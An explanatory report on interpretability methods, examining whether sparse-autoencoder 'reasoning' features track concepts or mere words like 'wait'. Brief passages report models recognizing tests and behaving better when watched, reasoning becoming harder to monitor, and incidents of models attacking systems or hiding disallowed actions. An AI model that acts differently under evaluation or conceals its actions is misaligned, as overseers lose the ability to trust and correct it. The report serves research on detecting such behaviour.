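# Evaluating Mechanistic Explanations: High-Level Causal Features versus Surface Lexical Cues

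## Background: features, labels and interventions

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour by splitting the network into parts and working out what each part does. In language models, these parts are often features. A feature is a direction or unit in the model's internal activations that researchers propose as the representation of something, such as a city, a bug in a program or a state of doubt. Claims about abstract features are easy to get wrong because texts about an abstract concept tend to share certain words, and a feature may respond to those words rather than to the concept.

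Suppose a researcher runs a model on worked solutions to maths problems and on ordinary web text, and finds a feature that activates strongly on the solutions and hardly at all on the web text. The feature may track reasoning, or it may detect only the word "wait", which is common in the solutions (the model writes it before going back to check a step) and rare in the web text.

The example comes from Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, which also describes a complication. If the researcher strengthens the feature, the model writes "wait" more often and may well then check its work, since that is what usually follows the word. The researcher then sees more reflection in the output, although the feature carries no information about reflection.

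Something close to this happens in real models. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, studied a small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, in which 193 of 500 sampled reasoning traces contained some form of "wait". They ranked 32,768 features by how much each one raised or lowered the probability that "wait" comes next. Strengthening the top-ranked features often made the output collapse into "WaitWait...". They guessed that these features contribute to the word itself, but could not tell whether the features also trigger any pattern of reasoning. The bottom-ranked features, which make "wait" less likely, had more varied effects. One sent the model back to its initial approach, and another filled the text with expressions of doubt. These observations are suggestive at most, because they come from continuations of a single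 prompt.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. "Wait" and "wait" are different tokens, so Troitskii and colleagues had to track several of them. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as having two blocks. The attention block gathers information from the current and earlier positions in the text, and the feed-forward block then processes each position separately.

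Both blocks add their output to a running vector, the residual stream. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update at each token position as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{FFN}},$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ and the two $\Delta$ terms are the contributions of attention and of the feed-forward block. After the last layer the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by a matrix that yields one score for every token in the vocabulary. A final function, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

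In this report, an activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. Because attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, the activation at "wait" depends on everything before it. A feature at that position could therefore distinguish a "wait" in the middle of a proof from a "wait" in a story about a bus stop. Researchers have to test whether a given feature does so.

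### Why researchers moved away from single neurons

A neuron is a single number inside the feed-forward block. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues argued that neurons are poor units to study because many respond to unrelated things. One neuron in their small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In an older vision model, one neuron responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

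One proposed cause is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. This can work if the features are rare, because only a few are then active at once and the network can usually distinguish which combination produced a given activation.

Bricken and colleagues also give a small calculation in which a neuron mixes meanings without any superposition. Take a model with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common situations, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model is right every time in A and has to guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it turns on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training lowers the loss, so it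 favours the neuron with two meanings. (How strong the case against neurons is today is a separate matter.)

### The sparse autoencoder

If features are directions that cut across neurons, something has to find the directions. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second network that researchers train to rebuild the first network's activations from a few active features out of a large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, write it as an encoder, a decoder and a loss:

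$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_{i,\cdot}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right)$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[R + \lambda S\right],\qquad R = \lVert\hat{\mathbf{x}}-\mathbf{x}\rVert_2^2,\qquad S = \sum_{i=1}^{F}\lVert\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}\rVert_2\,f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

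| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| $\mathbf{x}$ | the model's activation, a vector of $D$ numbers |
| $F$ | the number of features in the dictionary, usually much larger than $D$ |
| $\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_{i,\cdot}$ | row $i$ of the encoder matrix: the weights that compute feature $i$ from the activation |
| $b^{\text{enc}}_i$ | an offset that sets how large the weighted sum must be before feature $i$ activates |
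| ReLU | a function that replaces negative numbers with zero |
| $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ | the value of feature $i$; the feature is active when this is above zero |
| $\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$ | column $i$ of the decoder matrix: the direction of feature $i$ in activation space |
| $\mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}$ | a constant vector, the same for every input |
| $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ | the rebuilt activation |
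| $\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}$ | the average over the training activations |
| $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ | the length of a vector |
| $\lambda$ | the price of having features active |

In the loss, $R$ penalizes reconstruction error and $S$ penalizes active features, so the SAE uses few of them. $S$ includes the length of each decoder column because training could otherwise reduce $S$ by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening the columns to compensate.

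Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) uses an SAE on an open model. This SAE expands 4,096 numbers into 65,536 features, of which about 85 are active at a time, and explains 84.2% of the variance.

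Nothing in the loss refers to meaning, and Ma and colleagues argue that the sparsity term tilts SAEs towards features like the "wait" detector. They model an activation on reasoning text as $\mathbf{h} = a\mathbf{v}_1 + b\mathbf{g}$. Here $\mathbf{v}_1$ is the direction of a recurring cue, and $\mathbf{g}$ is random variation spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions, standing for the many ways to word and arrange the same argument. Then they hand the SAE a perfect dictionary, with one feature for each of the $k$ directions. Under a slightly simplified loss, the best code shrinks every coordinate by $\lambda/2$ and sets to zero any coordinate smaller than that. The cue sits in one large coordinate and survives with a small loss. The rest of the activation lies in many small coordinates, most of which vanish, and the expected squared length that remains is at most

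$$b^2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u},\qquad u=\frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}.$$

With $a=b=1$, $\lambda=0.4$ and 100 directions of variation, the code keeps 64% of the cue's squared length and at most about 5% of everything else. Ma and colleagues present this result as motivation for their experiments, which seems the right weight to give it. It depends on the variation being spread equally in all directions. If reasoning text varied in a handful of common patterns, an SAE could represent each with its own feature. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) also raises broader doubts about whether SAEs find real structure at all, since SAEs with some parts frozen at random values scored nearly the same as fully trained ones.

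### From activating texts to a label

The features in a trained SAE have index numbers but no names. To find out what a feature such as 61104 represents, researchers usually run a large body of text through the model and look at the passages where the feature's value is highest. Templeton and colleagues show examples from the top 20 texts for each feature, and Troitskii and colleagues collected the top 100 from 200,000 samples.

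Each feature then needs a label. Because there are tens of thousands of features, another language model usually writes the labels. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, trace this practice to 2023 work by Bills and colleagues, who asked GPT-4 to explain each neuron of GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model, from the text samples that most strongly activated it. Other groups later applied the same procedure to SAE features.

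The other way in starts from the concept. The researcher takes one set of texts that has it and one that doesn't, and looks for features that tell the two apart. Ma and colleagues, following earlier work, take a feature's highest value in each text and compute Cohen's d,

$$d = \frac{m_{\text{reasoning}} - m_{\text{other}}}{s},$$

where the two $m$ terms are the feature's averages on the reasoning texts and on the other texts, and $s$ is the pooled standard deviation. They keep the 100 features with the largest d. In their main experiments the average d of those 100 ran from 0.675 to 1.043, a medium to large difference by the usual conventions, so features that separate the two kinds of text are not hard to find. Taking the highest value in each text is reasonable when texts differ in length. It also means that one "wait" is enough to give a whole passage a high score.

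Galichin and colleagues used a version of this approach to make a claim about reasoning. They compared DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces with reference solutions to the same problems and chose ten words that were much more frequent in the traces. Then they scored each feature by how much of its activity fell near those words, from two tokens before to three tokens after, and lowered the scores of features that responded to only a few of the ten. This rule penalizes a feature that detects only "wait", but not one that detects a family of such words.

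The score left 200 candidates. Galichin and colleagues read the activating examples for each and kept 46 that seemed to express uncertainty, exploration or reflection. GPT-4o then described what each of the 46 does, based on text the model produced while the researchers turned the feature up or down. Finally, they tested whether strengthening a feature helps the model solve problems. Strengthening feature 61104 gave the best result, raising accuracy on the 30-problem AIME 2024 maths competition from 53.3% to 66.7%, a gain of four problems. They conclude that such features are causally linked to reasoning behaviour. However, the search began from a list of words, so features that merely promote those words could explain many of the later results.

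### Ablation, steering and interchange interventions

Reading the texts that activate a feature shows only what the feature correlates with. To learn what the feature does, researchers change the model's internal state and observe how the output changes.

Ablation means removing a feature from the activations, for instance by setting its value to zero, and measuring what changes. Troitskii and colleagues ranked their features by an estimate of how far the probability of "wait" would fall if each feature's value were zero.

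Steering adds a feature's direction to the activations, or raises the feature's value, while the model generates text. It can also subtract the direction. When Troitskii and colleagues did this with their top features, "wait" disappeared from the output.

An interchange intervention runs the model on one input while replacing part of its internal state with the corresponding state from a run on another input. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, the model would answer "Italy", but replacing the output of one feed-forward block with that block's output on a second prompt changes the answer to "France".

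The replacement can also be a set of SAE features. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein had two small models solve school maths problems with and without written-out steps, then moved a few features from the runs with steps into the runs without them.

### Three claims in one sentence

"This feature represents reasoning" makes at least three claims at once, and evidence for one of them may say little about the others.

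One claim is that the feature responds to reasoning, so that when it is active, reasoning is reliably present. Templeton and colleagues call this specificity. Activating texts and comparisons of two corpora can test this, but only for the texts the researcher used. The "wait" detector does very well on the two piles of text at the start of this section, but it would do badly on a story about waiting at a bus stop, or on a proof that never uses the word "wait".

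Another claim is that the model uses the feature, so changing its value changes what the model does next. Templeton and colleagues list this separately, as influence on behaviour. The "wait" detector may well meet this condition too, if strengthening it makes the model write "wait" and writing the word leads it to start checking. Steering is limited as evidence because it shows what the model does when someone pushes the feature to an unusual value, and the feature's role in an undisturbed run could be smaller or different.

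Only the remaining claim, that reasoning is the right level of description, fails for the "wait" detector. On the original texts, "detects the word 'wait'" and "represents reasoning" predict the same activations. On new texts their predictions differ, and the narrower description stays accurate. Bricken and colleagues ask that an account of a feature's downstream effects be consistent with the account of what activates it. This helps, but a word detector that promotes the same word easily meets that condition. Other abstract labels raise the same question about the level of description. Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception but warned against reading too much into them, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different.

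Ma and colleagues allow that a feature might respond partly to a cue word and partly to the reasoning around it. They also allow that a model's reasoning might be spread over so many features that no single one should be called a reasoning feature.

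## What a feature must do to count as a high-level causal unit

Published definitions of a feature tend to be looser than the claims researchers make about particular features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, defines a feature for a concept as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts the concept and is causally relevant to it. Even the "wait" detector can satisfy this definition for the concept of reasoning on the texts where the researcher found it. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) adopts a stricter requirement from Freiesleben, that a feature should activate together with a concept and take on the concept's functional role.

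That higher bar amounts to five criteria, and for each one there is an observation that would count against the feature.

| Criterion | What it requires | What would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | The feature responds to the concept across different wordings. | It stays inactive on a passage that clearly has the concept but none of the usual words. |
| Specificity | It stays silent on texts that share only the words. | It activates on a story about waiting for a bus. |
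| Necessity | Removing it impairs the behaviour. | The behaviour survives, and no backup route explains why. |
| Sufficiency | Setting it produces the behaviour. | At values the feature normally reaches, nothing changes except the choice of words. |
| Use | Later layers treat its value as the concept's value. | In ordinary runs, later layers get the concept from somewhere else or react to the feature as a sign of something else. |

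Coverage and specificity resemble construct validity, an older idea from psychology, where researchers design tests for things they cannot observe directly, such as personality. A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. According to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on language model benchmarks, one sign of this is that the test's results correlate with those of tests for similar phenomena and not with others. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, a web page that applies this vocabulary to SAE features, gives the example of a "deception" feature, which should activate on deception but not on sarcasm, fiction or hypotheticals. Researchers rarely check this. They more often cite the feature's top-activating texts, which cannot refute the label because someone wrote the label by reading them.

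The changes a feature should survive depend on what it is claimed to represent. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, notes that a grammatical feature should keep tracking its contrast when the words change, while a lexical feature need not. A feature labelled "the word 'wait'" can fail to activate on "hold on" and still fit its label.

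Necessity is harder to test than it looks. If the model carries the same information along two routes, removing one may change nothing even though the model was using it. SAEs also rebuild activations imperfectly, so a researcher who replaces the activation with an edited reconstruction removes the feature and, along with it, everything the SAE failed to capture. Lamsiyah and colleagues give an edit that avoids the second problem. In the notation of the previous section it is

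$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}(\mathbf{f}' - \mathbf{f}),$$

where $\mathbf{f}$ holds the feature values before the edit and $\mathbf{f}'$ the values after it. Everything the SAE missed stays in $\mathbf{x}'$, although the edited activation may still be one that the model never produces by itself. The same worry applies to sufficiency: Mechanistic Validity puts typical steering strengths at five to ten times a feature's usual activation.

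### Red, scarlet and the right level

Philosophers of causation have used an example from Stephen Yablo to study what makes a cause "high-level". A trainer teaches a pigeon to peck at red targets of any shade and at nothing else. The trainer then shows it a scarlet target, and it pecks. The question is whether the pigeon pecked because the target was scarlet or because it was red.

Red seems the better answer, and Yablo's *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* gives a precise reason. One candidate cause screens off another if the effect would still have occurred had the first been present without the second. Red screens off scarlet, since a crimson target would also have drawn a peck. A proportional cause is enough for its effect and contains nothing superfluous. But "the target had some colour" is too broad, as The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) points out, and it is also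 false as a causal claim, because a blue target draws no peck.

Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, treats proportionality as a matter of degree. Under his minimal test for causation, X causes Y if some intervention that changes X would change Y. "Scarlet" passes, since changing the target from scarlet to blue stops the pecking, but it omits the fact that other reds work too. Once the investigator has fixed which effect needs explaining, Woodward prefers, among causal claims that pass the minimal test, those that more fully represent what the effect depends on.

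He adopted this wording partly because of a counterexample from Franklin-Hall, in which a variable has only two values, scarlet and cyan, and the pigeon pecks at one and not the other. The variable perfectly predicts the pigeon's behaviour on every target it covers, but it describes the pigeon poorly because it covers so few targets. Comparing reasoning traces with web text has a similar limitation. A researcher who finds a feature that separates the two has learned only how the feature behaves on those two kinds of text.

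On Woodward's account, to call a cause "high-level" is just to say that the finer details are conditionally irrelevant to its effect. Once we know whether the target is red, its exact shade makes no further difference to whether the pigeon pecks. Similarly, rethinking is a high-level cause of checking in a language model if, once we know whether the text expresses rethinking, its exact wording makes no further difference to whether the model checks its work. This will rarely hold perfectly, so it makes sense to ask how nearly it holds.

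The coarse description need not be the only correct one. A complete list of shades, each marked "peck" or "no peck", would describe the pigeon's behavior as well as "red" does. Likewise, a complete list of the wordings that activate a feature would be as accurate as the right concept label. But nobody can write out such a list for a natural language, and Woodward's criterion is for choosing among explanations that people can state.

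Woodward's other condition is stability, which concerns whether a causal relationship continues to hold when background conditions change. A causal claim can meet one condition without meeting the other. "Red causes pecking" is well proportioned, but it would be unstable if it held only while the pigeon was hungry.

### When "wait" is the better cause, and when rethinking is

The "wait" feature activating and the model checking its work are different effects, so they can have different causes, which are easy to confuse.

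For activation, four short texts are enough to separate the main possibilities:

| Text | Word detector | Rethinking feature | Needs both | Either is enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Wait, that sign is wrong." | active | active | active | active |
| "Wait here for the bus." | active | silent | silent | active |
| "Hold on, that sign is wrong." | silent | active | silent | active |
| "The bus is red." | silent | silent | silent | silent |

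A comparison of reasoning traces with web text mostly uses the first and last rows, where all four columns agree. The middle rows distinguish the columns. If the feature activates on the bus stop example but not on "hold on", the word is the better-proportioned cause of its activation, and if the pattern is reversed, the concept is. In the "needs both" column, neither description is adequate alone, much as with another of Yablo's pigeons, which pecks only at patches that are both red and round.

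The last column is awkward because it tempts people to invent a broader concept that covers everything. Franklin-Hall raised a version of this worry. If tickling the pigeon also makes it peck, proportionality might seem to favour a single cause, "red target or tickling". Woodward replies that they should remain two causes, because an experimenter can vary them separately and can block one by blindfolding the pigeon without affecting the other. The same reply applies to a feature that responds to ten words associated with reflection. If the model builds the feature from ten separate word detectors, and a researcher can disable one while the other nine keep working, then ten separate causes, one for each word, describe it better than the single label "reflection".

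Suppose someone inserts "wait" into a half-finished solution and the model rechecks its last step. If "hold on" has the same effect, "wait" is too narrow a description of the cause, and something like "an expression of doubt" is better. If only "wait" works, perhaps because training paired that word with checking, the word itself is the right level of description. If "wait" prompts checking in a proof but not in a recipe, the causal relationship is real but unstable, and an accurate claim must specify that it applies to proofs.

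A single feature could detect a word and still trigger behaviour that depends on a concept, if later computation treats the written word as one of many expressions of doubt. Calling the word detector a reasoning feature would attribute to it an abstraction that occurs later, when the model processes the text it has written.

### Features that meet some criteria and fail others

Meeting one or two of the criteria does not guarantee that a feature meets the rest, as a few hypothetical features show.

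A feature that is active on every token of mathematical text will be active whenever a proof expresses doubt, so it has coverage there, but it has no specificity. A feature that activates only on "wait" immediately after an equation is more specific, since it does not activate on "wait" in a sentence about a bus stop. But it has poor coverage, because it also does not activate when the doubt is expressed as "hold on".

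A feature can carry information that the model never uses. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, imagine throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment could work out from the ripples which word went in, but this would not show that the pond represents the word. A direction in the activations can likewise carry accurate information about doubt even if no later layer uses it, in which case removing or setting it has no effect.

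A feature can be necessary for a behavior without being sufficient, which is common in any system that combines conditions. Suppose a model checks its work only when one feature marks doubt and another marks that the solution is unfinished. Removing the doubt feature stops the checking, but turning it on after the final answer does nothing. A feature can also be sufficient without being necessary. If the model has two copies of the doubt feature and later layers respond to whichever is larger, turning on one copy produces checking, but removing that copy changes nothing.

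The hardest case to detect is a feature that passes the other four tests and fails only the test of use. Suppose part of an activation consists of two numbers, $(p, q)$. The first is 1 when the text expresses doubt and 0 otherwise, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0 in ordinary runs, though changing it would affect later layers. The information about doubt that the model does use, $r$, is also 1 or 0 and travels by another route. The model checks its work whenever $r + 2q$ is above one half. Suppose a researcher then proposes the diagonal direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ as the doubt feature.

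The direction's value is $1/\sqrt{2}$ when there is doubt and 0 when there isn't, so coverage and specificity are perfect. On a text with doubt, removing the direction turns $(1, 0)$ into $(\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$, so the sum $r + 2q$ drops from 1 to 0 and the checking stops. On a text without doubt, setting the direction to $1/\sqrt{2}$ turns $(0, 0)$ into $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, so the sum rises from 0 to 1 and the checking starts. But in an undisturbed run $q$ is always 0, so only $r$ contributes to the sum. The researcher could discover this by removing $p$ alone and then $q$ alone, since neither removal changes anything.

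This also happens in practice. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case with the same structure from Makelov and colleagues (2024), in which an edit changed the model's answer through a route the model had not used before.

A feature can also meet the use criterion while being unreliable. A model might treat every "wait" as a sign of error, so that a story about a bus stop sends it looking for a mistake. In that model, the "wait" detector is the variable for doubt, even though it often activates when nothing is wrong. A label that gives only how the model uses the feature ("represents doubt") or only what activates it ("detects 'wait'") will mislead some readers.

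### Three standards of success

Researchers disagree about how many of these criteria a feature should have to meet, largely because they want features for different purposes.

The most demanding standard is that a feature must be a variable the model itself uses. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) require a mechanistic explanation to refer to real entities inside the model, trace a step-by-step causal chain and make predictions that could fail. They worry that plausible explanations can be confabulations, and cite two research groups that gave convincing but contradictory accounts of the mechanism by which the same model performs the same algorithmic task.

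To choose between rival explanations, they collect "explanatory virtues" from the philosophy of science and define them formally. Accuracy is the probability of the data that researchers used to build the explanation, given that explanation. Fruitfulness is the same quantity for data they had not yet seen. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit improves the balance

$$\log(\text{accuracy}) - \text{complexity}.$$

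By these criteria, the two descriptions of the "wait" detector are equally accurate but differ in fruitfulness. Someone could defend the label "represents reasoning" by adding exceptions ("reasoning, but not when phrased as 'hold on'"), but each exception makes the label more complex, and after a few, the label "detects the word 'wait'" scores better.

This standard is difficult for SAEs to meet. Mechanistic Validity observes that an SAE constructs the features it then measures, and that training runs with different random seeds produce dictionaries with low overlap for most features. Overall, it rates typical SAE features as weak on every kind of validity it considers. The page applies a checklist to published work and contains no new measurements, but it is fair to ask, as it does, whether a different method would have found the same feature.

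Intervention results are enough to meet a second standard. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions, SAE dictionary elements and circuit nodes among the things people call features, and finds that their common trait is that researchers can intervene on them. If nobody agrees on what a model's true variables look like, it is reasonable to focus on the effects of changing something. *Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly leaves open what mathematical form features have, and warns that a direction researchers can manipulate may be only one of many representations of a concept.

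The diagonal direction is an example of what can pass this standard. That may be acceptable to someone who only wants to control the model. Lamsiyah and colleagues say that a feature can remain useful for control even when its mechanistic interpretation fails. It becomes a problem when someone cites a successful edit as evidence of what the model was doing before the edit.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 1 December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued for a third standard, usefulness. The team said it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and would measure progress with proxy tasks, objective tasks that give empirical feedback and stand in for a larger safety goal.

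The main reason is that researchers easily fool themselves, and the team cites its own work as an example. It spent much of 2024 on SAEs, judging them by how well they traded off reconstruction against sparsity, and learned little about whether they deliver interpretable representations. It learned more from proxy tasks. The team had predicted that classifiers built on SAE features would perform better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. SAEs were useful for discovering unexpected things, such as a hidden goal in a model.

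Nanda and colleagues cite Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a success. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0% because the model had become much better at recognizing tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to roughly 8%. This result is valuable whether the direction represents awareness of being tested or something narrower, such as test-like phrasing.

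The team also describes how its standard can fail. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", would do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception, so a surface cue can pass a proxy task. The team suggests continually asking where the task and the real goal might diverge, and testing on different data. It also accepts falsifiable predictions from a hypothesis about the model as proxy tasks. By that definition, a test of whether a feature survives paraphrase would count as a proxy task, which makes this standard closer to the stricter ones than the rhetoric makes it seem.

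*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, argues that interpretability methods have to compete with black-box methods despite having more overhead, so researchers end up keeping whatever performs best, whether or not it explains anything. This seems a real risk for research on how models represent abstract concepts, where a simple word detector may score as well as a better explanation on most benchmarks.

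Anthropic's team has moved in a similar direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey writes that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year it has shifted towards work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with new research that describes model cognition at different levels of abstraction.

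Part of the reasoning is that models reveal less of their thinking in writing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's team also helps investigate incidents in which models attacked real systems or tried to hide disallowed actions. Lindsey writes that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

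To explain why a model acted as it did, an investigator needs more than a feature that can be used to steer the model. If a "concealment" feature was active when a model deleted a log file, the finding matters only under two conditions. The feature would have been inactive during a routine clean-up described in the same words, and the model was using the feature when it deleted the file, without anyone steering it.

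## Testing features with inserted words and paraphrases

To tell word detectors from concept detectors, Ma and colleagues inserted a feature's most activating words into passages that contained no reasoning. They also had a language model reword passages of reasoning to see whether the feature would stop activating.

### The reasoning features in question

Among the claims that prompted these tests is that of Galichin and colleagues, whose search for reasoning features began with ten words typical of DeepSeek-R1's traces. They left out words that are also very common in books. Each feature $i$ then received the score

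$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{\text{near}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{near}}}\,H_i^{0.7} - \frac{\mu_i^{\text{far}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{far}}}.$$

Here $\mu_i^{\text{near}}$ is the feature's average value on tokens close to one of the ten words, and $\mu_i^{\text{far}}$ is its average on all other tokens. The sums run over every feature in the dictionary. $H_i$ measures how evenly the feature's activity spreads over the ten words, from 0 to 1. A feature active near only one word has $H_i = 0$ and cannot score above zero. But a feature that responds equally to two of the words keeps 43% of the first term, and one that responds to five keeps 78%, so the score only mildly penalizes features that detect a few words.

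Galichin and colleagues read activating examples to cut 200 candidate features to 46. They required that the relevant concept be reliably present whenever the feature was active, that the feature activate in varied reasoning tasks, and that it promote tokens that fit the concept. The examples all came from a corpus of reasoning traces, so this check couldn't detect a feature that also activates on "wait" in a story about a bus stop.

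One of their two further pieces of evidence was steering. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, strengthening a feature raised accuracy by at least half a point for 9 of the 46 features, made little difference for 29, and lowered it by up to four points for the other 8. They tested the best nine, plus one that shortens the model's answers, on two more benchmarks and report consistent improvements for seven of the ten. They used MATH-500 both to choose these features and to report their gains, so some of the gain there is probably due to selection.

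The other was a study of when the features appear. Galichin and colleagues trained an SAE on the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and then continued its training on reasoning text, on the reasoning model, or on both. They counted a feature as present if a feature in the new SAE pointed in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). With the base model and ordinary text, none of the 46 features was present. With reasoning text alone, 4% were present, and with the reasoning model alone, none were. With both, 51% or 60% were present, depending on which was introduced first.

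This is evidence against the simplest word detector, which should appear as soon as a base model reads text full of "wait". It is weaker evidence against a feature that makes the model write "wait", since the model could acquire such a feature during the same fine-tuning that taught it to write the word often. Galichin and colleagues also concede that fine-tuning may rotate an existing direction, in which case their method would miss it.

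### Inserting words into ordinary text

Ma and colleagues used the same SAE, along with SAEs for five other models. From each, they selected the 100 features with the largest Cohen's d between reasoning traces and general text, rather than going through those 46 features. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about Galichin and colleagues' conclusions.

One set of traces came from s1K-1.1, a collection of 1,000 hard maths problems, and the other from General Inquiry, which covers science, logic puzzles, everyday decisions and philosophy. Ma and colleagues cut every text to at most 64 tokens, roughly 50 words. That is enough for the opening of a trace, where phrases like "First, I need to" are common, but not for much backtracking, so a feature for abandoning an approach halfway through a proof would have had little chance of being selected.

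The two datasets also produced largely different lists of 100 candidate features. The lists shared between 11 and 32 features in each of the six combinations of model and layer that Ma and colleagues compared. A general reasoning feature should appear on both lists, so most of the candidates were doubtful as general reasoning features even before the word-insertion tests.

For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues ranked tokens by the feature's average value over every occurrence of the token in the traces. They ranked pairs and triples of adjacent tokens in the same way. Then they inserted top-ranked items into general text by eight methods. Four methods use three tokens from the feature's top ten, placing them at the start of the text, inserting them at intervals, substituting them for random words, or adding them as a comma-separated list. A fifth method inserts two pairs, and a sixth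 inserts one triple. The last two insert tokens together with words that often come before them.

They compared the feature's highest value in 500 altered texts with its highest value in 500 unaltered ones, again using Cohen's d. The method with the largest effect determined the feature's class:

| Class | Largest effect of insertion |
| --- | --- |
| Token-driven | $d \ge 0.8$, with $p < 0.01$ |
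| Partially token-driven | $0.5 \le d < 0.8$, with $p < 0.01$ |
| Weakly token-driven | $0.2 \le d < 0.5$, with $p < 0.05$ |
| Context-dependent | $d < 0.2$, or $p \ge 0.05$ |

The next table gives the number of features in each class, in that order.

| Model and layer | Maths traces | General Inquiry traces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 17 | 54 / 10 / 15 / 21 | 47 / 11 / 25 / 17 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 23 / 6 / 16 / 55 | 33 / 8 / 15 / 44 |
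| Gemma-3-12B, layer 27 | 38 / 16 / 21 / 25 | 29 / 16 / 19 / 36 |
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 17 | 58 / 13 / 19 / 10 | 46 / 15 / 18 / 21 |
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 22 | 63 / 9 / 18 / 10 | 47 / 13 / 18 / 22 |
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 27 | 66 / 9 / 14 / 11 | 39 / 15 / 18 / 28 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | 46 / 12 / 19 / 23 | 25 / 14 / 20 / 41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 37 / 18 / 28 / 17 | 26 / 17 / 24 / 33 |
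| Gemma-2-9B, layer 21 | 6 / 7 / 23 / 42 | 6 / 4 / 33 / 57 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 2 / 18 / 36 / 44 | 1 / 7 / 35 / 57 |

(Only 78 features of Gemma-2-9B passed the selection thresholds on the maths traces.)

The paper's headline figure is that insertion activates 45% to 90% of the candidates. This includes effects as small as $d = 0.2$. If the values followed bell curves, a random altered text would have a higher value than a random unaltered one only 56% of the time at $d = 0.2$, and 71% of the time at $d = 0.8$. In the 14 main configurations (the first seven rows of the table), strongly token-driven features make up 23% to 66% of the candidates. When those rows are pooled, 44% of the candidates are strongly token-driven, 12% partially, 18% weakly and 26% context-dependent.

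The abstract gives the 45% to 90% range for 22 configurations, but the range describes only those 14. In the two Gemma-2 models, at most 8% of candidates were strongly token-driven and about half did not respond to insertion. In two runs on Gemma-3-4B that ranked candidates by AUROC or by how often they activate, 95% and 96% responded. Anyone making a claim about "SAE features" in general would have to explain why model families differ so much.

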